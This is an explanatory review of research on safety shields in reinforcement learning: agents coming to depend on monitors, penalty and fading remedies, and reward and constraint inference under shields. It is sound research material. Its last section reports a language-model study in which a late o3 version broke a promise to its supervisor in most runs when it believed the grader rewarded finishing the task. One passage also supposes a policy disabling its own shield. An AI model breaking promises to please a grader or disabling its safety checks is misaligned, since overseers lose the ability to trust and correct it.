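Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, found that agents sometimes come to depend on a safety monitor. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested the agents with and without the monitor.

The pendulum agents trained with PPO balanced as well without the monitor as with it, unless they had learned from the monitor's corrected actions instead of their own proposals. In a two-dimensional docking task, one group of PPO agents docked in 92 percent of runs with the monitor and 34 percent without it. Results also varied within groups, so the random numbers used in a training run partly determined whether the agent came to depend on the monitor.

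An agent can depend on a monitor for safety even if it can complete the task without one. A different type of monitor enforced a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. Agents docked in 85 percent of runs with this monitor and 83 percent without it, but without it they broke the limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Similar agents that had received a small penalty for each intervention broke it on about one step per run.

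Yang and colleagues found a larger effect in the navigation task of *CBF-RL*. The agent trained with a shield but no penalty succeeded in 98.8 percent of layouts with the shield on, but only 38.7 percent with it off. That was worse than the 51.4 percent for an agent trained with neither a shield nor a penalty, which had at least hit some obstacles during training.

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, looked for the cause in the trained agents' value estimates. Their simulated robot had to drive past one obstacle to a goal, with a reward of 10 for arriving and −10 for a collision. Collisions did not end the run. They trained ten agents under a shield and calculated each critic's estimate of future reward at every point in the arena. For a robot facing the obstacle, the critics gave high positive values to points inside the obstacle. With the shield off, the agents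 drove straight through it, and so did a real four-wheeled robot using one of the policies. The critics had probably extrapolated from the values of nearby points, as they had no data for the area inside the obstacle.

Agents trained with a mask can keep more useful behaviour after it is removed. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from agents that had reached a return of 40 in their resource-harvesting game. The return fell to 33.5, 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4 on the four maps, from smallest to largest. On the larger maps, the agents spent most of their 200 steps giving commands to units that didn't exist. They still did far better than agents trained with penalties for invalid commands, which had hardly learned the task. However, an invalid command only wastes a step in this game, and if each one had been a crash, few runs would have earned any reward.

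### How large a penalty has to be

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how the size of an intervention penalty affects dependence. They trained drones to fly the figure-eight path with the shield on and a penalty on the squared size of each correction. The returns below leave out the penalty itself:

| Penalty weight | Return with the shield | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
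| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The drone trained with a weight of 1 performed best with the shield on, but it hardly followed the path with the shield off. The reward at each step is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from the path in metres. A return of 214 out of 250 corresponds to a constant distance of about 28 centimetres, and a return of 31 to about a metre. The policy therefore depended on the shield for flying as well as for safety. It could propose commands that were useless on their own because the shield turned them into good ones.

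With a penalty weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the shield. But without it the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights went much worse than average. Every policy in the study broke the safety limits once the shield was off, although policies with larger weights did so less often. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty never needs a correction, but in practice training stops at a policy that is only close to the best, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the shield on.

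In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, most of the improvement over an agent trained with neither a shield nor a penalty came from the penalty. An agent trained with both succeeded in 99.0 percent of layouts with the shield on and 92.7 percent with it off. An agent trained with the penalty alone succeeded in 91.9 percent, and chance could explain the difference from 92.7 percent. When the experimenters added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to 91.7 against 87.6 percent. The shield mainly added safety and speed during training.

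The same method worked on a humanoid robot. After training in simulation, the robot operated without a shield. It walked around obstacles that its operator's commands would have driven it into, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. A robot trained without the method caught its feet on those steps. *HULK* (2026) uses a similar procedure for a humanoid that has to apply force to objects while walking. The simulator executes the corrected joint positions, the algorithm updates the policy using the policy's original proposals, and a penalty discourages corrections. The designers remove the shield and the penalty before the robot is deployed, and state that the remaining policy doesn't inherit the shield's guarantee.

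Penalties don't always prevent dependence on the monitor. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task, the success rate of agents with a penalty fell from 73 to 46 percent when the first type of monitor was off. In the three-dimensional version, agents with the same penalty did as well without the monitor (92 percent) as with it (89 percent).

### Fading the shield out

Designers can let a few blocked actions happen instead of penalising them. Carr and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE on six tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In two of the conditions, they kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. They then either switched it off at once or faded it out by applying it at each step with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0. The table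 gives the average number of violations per task, with at most one violation counted per episode.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

After the sudden switch, the agents broke the safety rules in about 47 percent of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Fading the shield reduced violations to a tiny fraction of that. Violations were rare during training partly because the shield was still acting on many steps, but they were also very rare after training.

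Suppose a policy would choose a dangerous action on one visit in five. If the shield suddenly disappears, the agent comes to harm that often. If the shield fades gradually and at first still acts 95 percent of the time, the agent comes to harm on only one visit in a hundred. Each accident makes the policy less likely to choose the dangerous action, so by the time the shield acts only half the time, the policy may hardly ever choose it.

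In Carr and colleagues' study, even the agents that lost their shield suddenly did better than those that had never had one, unlike the Snake agents. This could be because Carr and colleagues' agents continued to learn after the shield was off, while the Snake agents went straight to the test. Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents were also a weak baseline. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, and in another task, random movement reached the goal in about 1 percent of episodes. Agents that rarely reach a goal have little to learn from. The shielded agents found the reward early and kept that knowledge after losing the shield.

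Guerrier and colleagues faded their shield by having the robot execute a weighted average of the policy's steering command and the shield's, and steadily reducing the shield's weight over 5 million steps. After 1 million steps, the critic's map looked almost the same as that of the agents with a permanent shield, so the agent had learned to reach the goal but not to avoid the obstacle. By the end of training, the values inside the obstacle were negative, the shield had almost nothing left to correct, and the robot avoided the obstacle without it. The robot had also learned to drive out of the obstacle if it started inside, which an agent can't learn under a shield that always keeps it out.

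Fading out the shield teaches an agent safety only if the reward function penalizes the harm. In the mazes, the penalty for a trap was 1,000. But the robot on the ledge earns 10 for cutting the corner, so if its designers faded out the shield, it would learn to cut the corner. Könighofer and colleagues note more generally that an agent can learn a safe policy only if the reward covers all the relevant safety rules. An intervention penalty doesn't have this limitation, because the shield's rules determine when it applies.

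Carr and colleagues' agents also kept part of the shield's machinery. Their input included the set of states the agent might be in, which comes from the same list of possible transitions as the shield. The trained policy can't run without this input, so engineers who remove such a shield still need the list to be right.

### Training on the shield's corrections

The algorithm can also record the shield's substitute action as if the policy had chosen it, so the policy learns to imitate the shield. The agent takes no dangerous actions, and nobody has to choose the size of a penalty.

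This was the worst method that Hamilton and colleagues tried with PPO. Pendulum agents trained this way had a return of 851 with the monitor and 307 without it. Without the monitor, they let the pendulum fall after an average of 65 out of 200 steps. In the two-dimensional docking task with the second type of monitor, PPO agents trained this way never docked. Soft actor-critic agents balanced the pendulum well with or without the monitor.

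This is probably because PPO is an on-policy method, and the monitor's substitute actions didn't come from the policy PPO was updating. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore store the policy's proposed action when they use on-policy algorithms, and treat storing the substitute as an option only for off-policy ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on executed actions but warns that a policy trained this way may rely on the shield. It suggests adding the size of the correction or a safety loss to the policy's training signal.

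Hamilton and colleagues describe a further option that they did not test. Some monitors check whether a proposed action is safe by simulating its outcome. The algorithm could add this simulated outcome to its training data, and the agent would then learn from simulated accidents, although what it learned would be only as accurate as the simulation.

### What the remedies cost during training

Intervention penalties leave the shield fully on, so they don't make training more dangerous. In the figure-eight task, about 0.22 percent of training steps broke a limit whatever the penalty weight. In training for real drone flights, which used a simulator with added noise, that share fell from 11.9 to 2.7 percent as the weight rose from 0.1 to 10, although it varied a lot between runs. A weight that is too high reduces reward, and one that is too low leaves the policy dependent on the shield.

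Fading the shield can't avoid accidents, because the agent learns from them. Carr and colleagues' 27 violations in 5,000 episodes would be acceptable if a robot vacuum cleaner were bumping into furniture, but not if it were falling down stairs. In a simulator, where all the robots in these studies were trained, accidents only take up time.

In a simulator, violations during training do no real harm, so safety is not a reason to train with a shield. Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising violations and training without a monitor most consistently produced agents that performed well without one. In Snake, too, the agent trained without a shield performed best once the shields were removed. The remaining reason to train with a shield is that the agent may otherwise learn too slowly or not at all. Guerrier and colleagues' agents never learned to reach the goal when they trained without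 a shield, even with a penalty for departing from the shield's advice. Guerrier and colleagues rewarded progress only when the agent reached the goal, whereas Yang and colleagues rewarded every step toward it.

### When the shield is meant to stay

If the shield will never be removed, the policy's behavior without it may not matter. The Snake results support this, since all four versions won between 906 and 925 games with a shield, a spread that chance could explain. The experiments by Oh and colleagues also support it, because training under a sufficiently permissive shield did not lower the final return.

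Some designs make use of the policy's dependence on the shield. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller chooses each command and how long to wait before the next, so that it communicates as rarely as possible. With the shield and its penalty, the average wait was 0.385 seconds for a pendulum and 0.281 seconds for a quadrotor. With both disabled, the averages were 0.266 and 0.222 seconds. The controller can wait longer with the shield because the shield will intervene if something goes wrong.

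Teaching a network to avoid unsafe actions can also have a side effect that masking them doesn't. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when an agent learns to avoid an invalid action in the states it visits, the change spreads through the shared parts of the network and suppresses the same action in states it hasn't visited, where it may be valid. For example, a robot vacuum that learns not to go east at the top of the stairs may also become reluctant to go east in a bedroom it hasn't cleaned yet.

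The reply assumes that the shield always works. A sensor can misread the state, an event can fall outside the model, or an online shield can finish its calculation too late. Suppose the shield misses one dangerous situation in a hundred. A policy that always proposes the dangerous action then comes to harm in 1 percent of such situations, compared with 0.05 percent for a policy that proposes it one time in twenty, provided that the second policy's mistakes are independent of the shield's. For the drone, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 added this second layer of protection. It raised the return without the shield from 31 to 211 and lowered the return with the shield on by less than 2 percent.

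## What shielded behaviour shows about the agent's goal

The four versions of the Snake agent won almost equally often with their shields on. An observer who saw only those games would have had little reason to expect the large differences that appeared without the shields. If a shield always blocks an action and the agent behaves optimally, no amount of observation can reveal what reward the agent's reward function assigns to that action.

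### Why prevention looks like aversion

Suppose the robot vacuum is at the top of the stairs, where a mask blocks east. Going north leads to the dock and is worth 0.9. Going east would end the run with a reward of x. The best achievable value V of each state satisfies

V(s) = max over allowed actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The maximum covers only allowed actions, so x appears nowhere in these equations. Changing it from +10 to −100 has no effect on the robot's best policy:

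| Reward for going east | Best action with the shield | Best action without it |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | North | East |
| 0 | North | North |
| −100 | North | North |

Even without the shield, rewards of 0 and −100 lead to the same choice, because both are below 0.9. To tell them apart, someone would have to place an extra reward of 5 at the bottom of the stairs and let the robot work out its best plan again. The robot would then go down if the reward for going east were 0, but not if it were −100.

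A shield also leads to the same behaviour as a large enough penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If we then replace the shield with a reward of −10 for each blocked action, taking such an action gives at most −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, while using only the other actions gives at least 0. The best policy so never takes a blocked action, and its choices among the rest stay the same. An observer can't tell from a robot's behaviour alone whether it is unable to go down the stairs or averse to them.

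The argument assumes a finite MDP with discounting, a safe action in every state the agent can reach, and a policy that is optimal under the shield. It also assumes that the reward for the blocked action can change without affecting any other reward. This last assumption fails if one penalty covers every fall, because the robot's behaviour elsewhere can then provide evidence about that penalty. For example, a shield with a risk threshold of 1 percent would let the robot use the polished strip, where it has a 0.5 percent chance of falling. If an optimal robot still takes the longer route, the penalty for a fall must be nearly three times the reward for docking, or larger.

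A policy that isn't optimal under the shield can also be evidence about the agent's goal. If a robot keeps taking the ledge even though the shield always stops it from cutting the corner there, it acts as if cutting the corner were valuable. But a high initial value in its value table would produce the same behaviour.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Even without a shield, many reward functions usually fit the behaviour from which an observer estimates a reward using inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data. A reward function is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set but not to a single function.

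Suppose the observer knows all the optimal actions in every state. A candidate reward R₂ then fits the data if there is some function Ψ for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the true reward. Ψ plays the part of the value function for the candidate reward.

When the agent could take an action but doesn't, we learn something about that action's reward, because it has to satisfy the inequality. If an unshielded robot goes north for a value of 0.9, its reward for going east must be below 0.9. The result from Skalse and colleagues also applies to the smaller MDP that a mask creates, although they don't discuss shields. If the mask removes east, the inequality for east disappears and its reward can be anything.

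Many methods assume instead that the agent makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. How often the robot goes down the stairs would then show how much it values going there, but an absolute shield keeps that frequency at zero whatever the value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that receive a bonus for randomness. It proves that their behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for state–action pairs that the agent never visits, which include all the blocked actions. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for some function Φ of the state, and doesn't change which policy is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

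The ambiguity matters most when someone uses the inferred reward to predict behaviour without the shield. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another, wherever the transition probabilities differ. Removing a post-shield changes those probabilities. Proposing east then takes the robot down the stairs instead of north, an outcome that never occurs in the data collected with the shield.

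An observer who doesn't know about the shield would probably infer that the robot strongly dislikes stairs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints that the model leaves out. Telling the observer about the shield removes the reason to infer a dislike, but doesn't show that the robot has none, since a robot can both dislike the stairs and be unable to reach them.

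### Inferring a constraint instead

Some methods infer what an agent is forbidden to do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and a model of the environment without the constraints. They assume the probability of a run is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. The algorithm searches for the constraint that would make the observed runs most probable.

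A ban makes some runs impossible and the remaining runs more probable. If the impossible runs had a total probability of p, the probability of N observed runs that respect the ban rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − p))ᴺ

Suppose an unconstrained robot would go down the stairs in 40 percent of runs, and the observed robot avoids them in all ten of its runs. A ban on the stairs makes those ten runs about 165 times as probable as they would be without one. If only 1 percent of unconstrained runs would use the stairs, the factor is about 1.1, which is very weak evidence of a ban. In a test on a small grid, the algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would almost never make that move.

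The search also needs a limit, because if any set of actions could be forbidden, the best explanation would always be a ban on everything the agent didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add simple bans one at a time and stop when another would barely improve the fit.

Another test of the method used 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm first learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, then used it to infer what had changed. It detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three others. The walks across the empty floor were essential because they showed where people would go with nothing in the way. If a policy receives its shield only after training, its earlier unshielded runs offer the same comparison, but a policy trained under a shield from the first step has no such runs.

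Later methods still need an assumption to decide whether behaviour is missing because of a constraint or because of the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so algorithms usually take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also assumes a known reward.

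One of the baselines in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) learns a separate reward for each demonstrator plus a penalty they all share. If robots with very different tasks all avoid the stairs, a shared rule is a reasonable guess, but a shared aversion to stairs could produce the same penalty.

In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) have robots infer each other's constraints from their movements, so that they can coordinate without communicating. The method uses the known structure of the safety filters to work backwards from filtered actions to the constraints. They give conditions under which this inference is possible, and test the method on four-legged robots. This problem differs from the one about the stairs because the observer already knows that a filter is at work and only has to find out what it forbids.

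### Changing the choices or the stakes

The most direct way to test whether an agent is averse to an action or only prevented from taking it is to make the action available. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that feedback from a second environment can rule out reward functions that fit all possible feedback from the first. For a shielded agent, the second environment has to allow the blocked action. Watching the robot in ten more buildings with the same shield would provide no information about its reward for going down the stairs.

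Changing the rewards can also help distinguish a shield from a penalty. Suppose one robot has a shield that blocks the stairs and another has a penalty of 10 for using them. If a second dock with a reward of 50 is added downstairs, the penalised robot goes down because it can earn −10 + 0.9 × 50 = 35. The shielded robot stays upstairs whatever the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for constraints on average cost. Under certain conditions, an agent with such a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward

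r − ξc

where c is the cost and ξ is a suitable price for it. It is therefore tempting to ignore the constraint and learn the combined reward. But the right price depends on the environment and on the limit, so the combined reward may predict the wrong behaviour when either changes. They show that predictions carry over reliably to new transition probabilities and constraints only if the true reward is known up to a constant.

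These tests require an agent that responds to the change. A person or a planning program can reconsider when a new dock appears, but a trained policy with fixed parameters may keep choosing the same actions. Retraining it would show how the training process responds to the new reward, but not necessarily what the old policy was aiming at.

### The policy, the shield and the process that made them

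*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. An existing thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. By the same reasoning, the reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not.

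If someone moves the robot vacuum's dock and retrains the policy, the robot learns a new route, but the shield stays the same. If someone replaces the stairs with a safe ramp, retraining under the old shield doesn't change the robot's behaviour there, because the shield still blocks it from going east. Engineers would have to recompute the shield from a new model. The robot's route to the dock therefore comes from training, while its avoidance of the stairs comes from the process that produced the shield. An adaptive shield makes this distinction less clear, because it updates from new data about the effects of actions without an engineer's involvement.

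Kenton and colleagues also analyse the modified-action MDP of Langlois and Everitt. They treat the decision and the possibly overridden action as separate variables, and find that the best decision rule generally depends on how the overriding works. Engineers could test for this dependence by changing how often the shield intervenes, retraining the policy and checking whether its proposed actions change. But the analysis assumes an agent that responds optimally, and some algorithms ignore overrides even when this lowers their reward.

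Whether the policy and shield are one agent or two depends partly on the model's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an actor–critic system. A detailed model contains two agents, a critic that aims to estimate reward accurately and an actor that aims to choose actions the critic rates highly. A coarser model contains one agent that aims for reward. Both models are correct, but one that includes the critic and treats the actor as a mechanism leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its environment.

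There is a good case for treating the policy and a permanent shield as a single unit. Only executed actions affect people, and the shield's guarantee applies to those actions. Describing the combined system as one that reaches the dock and avoids the stairs also predicts what it will do in ordinary use. And the avoidance has a real purpose behind it, as with the thermostat, even if training never gave that purpose to the policy.

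But this description fails when the policy acts without a working shield. Engineers may switch off the shield or copy the policy to another robot, and a sensor fault may keep the shield from intervening. The description also hides conflict between the two parts, such as a policy that would disable its shield if it could reach the switch. Predictions should therefore be based on the combined system while the shield works and on the policy alone when it doesn't.

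### What proposals and intervention rates reveal

A post-shield can log the actions the policy proposes, which provides evidence missing from the executed actions. If the robot proposes moving east when that would take it down the stairs, its policy at least doesn't reliably avoid them. But a preference for the stairs is only one possible reason for the proposal.

A policy that always proposes east may have no preference for east over north. The learning update could give both actions the same value, and the software could break ties by picking whichever action the programmer listed first.

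The proposal may also be an untrained default, because some algorithms never update the value of a blocked action. Or the policy may be exploring. With four actions and an exploration rate of 10 percent, it proposes every action, including those it has learned to avoid, on at least 2.5 percent of visits. In continuous control, a policy may send extreme commands because it has learned that the shield turns them into useful ones, as one of the figure-eight drones did.

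A pre-shield leaves no unsafe proposals to log. Engineers can still read the scores the network gives unsafe actions before the mask is applied, but a score that received no direct training is weak evidence of a preference.

Intervention rates also depend on how often the agent faces a blocked action. Suppose two robots each cause ten interventions in 1,000 steps, all at the top of the stairs, where the shield blocks moving east. One robot was there ten times and proposed east every time. The other was there 500 times and proposed east on 2 percent of visits, which random exploration alone could explain. Their overall intervention rates are the same, so the difference only appears when interventions are counted per opportunity.

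A strict shield can also make a harmless policy look reckless, as when the shield designed for ice corrects a car on a dry road. These interventions show that the policy chose actions that the shield blocks, but they don't show that it would drive the car over the cliff without the shield.

After training with an intervention penalty, the robot may never propose east because it has learned only to avoid interventions. An observer may then make the opposite mistake and conclude that the robot has learned to avoid falls.

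### Value estimates and simulated runs

If an algorithm estimates action values, engineers can look up its estimate for a blocked action. Depending on the learning update, that estimate may be the value of the substitute action, that value minus a penalty, or the initial value. None of these is learned from the results of the blocked action, because the shield prevents the agent from taking it.

In a neural network, the estimate also depends on what the network has learned about other states and actions. Guerrier and colleagues' critic networks gave high values to the inside of an obstacle. These values correctly predicted that the robot would drive into the obstacle without a shield, but they were poor evidence that it had a goal of hitting it. Training several copies of the network with different initial parameters can help identify the source of such values. If the value of the blocked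 action varies widely between copies, it probably comes from the initial parameters. If all the copies agree, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the network's design.

Running the policy in a simulator without the shield gives the most direct evidence of what it would do. The engineers should freeze the policy first, since further training would change it. They should examine the first action the shield would have blocked separately from later ones, because up to that point the robot is in states familiar from training. Once it is on the stairs, its situation may be unlike anything in training, and its later actions may reflect that unfamiliarity more than any goal.

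Such a run still doesn't show why the robot chose the stairs, because a policy that is indifferent between two proposals may go down them as readily as one that prefers them. Repeating the test in many different rooms makes a coincidence less likely. If the robot goes out of its way to reach the stairs from several starting points, indifference at the top of the stairs can't explain its route. The conclusion also depends on how closely the simulator matches the real building.

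### Separating goals that coincide in training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) studies a similar problem in language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to do what they want behaves identically to one that aims to score well with the grader. The study doesn't involve shields, but it shows how to distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour in training.

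The method changes what the model believes about the grader. The experimenters trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and company leaders who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

(rate of the style in the copy where the grader prefers it) − (rate in the copy where the leaders prefer it)

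A positive result means that the model follows the grader more than it follows the leaders. Both preferences have to change because a model that learns only what the grader likes may generalize that preference to everyone else, as Højmark and colleagues observed in early experiments.

The method was applied to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew during the run. The results of comparisons between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less.

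Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. A late version broke its promise in 87 percent of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty. When these preferences were swapped, it broke its promise in 9 percent. An early version broke its promise in 40 and 24 percent of runs, respectively. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

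To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also warn that a model that doesn't respond may be indifferent to the grader or may have failed to use what it learned from the documents.

The same approach could show whether a robot trained with an intervention penalty has learned to avoid falls or only to avoid interventions. A simple policy has no beliefs that documents could change, so engineers would have to change the building in a simulator. They could replace the stairs with a ramp that the old shield would still block, and add a drop that the old shield would allow. With the shield off and the policy frozen, a robot that has learned to avoid falls should use the ramp and stay away from the drop,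 while one that has learned only where the shield intervenes should do the reverse. Both changes are needed because a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar would also stay away from the drop, but it would not use the ramp. The robot would need sensors and training that let it recognise ramps and drops, since otherwise its choices would be weak evidence of what it was trying to avoid.
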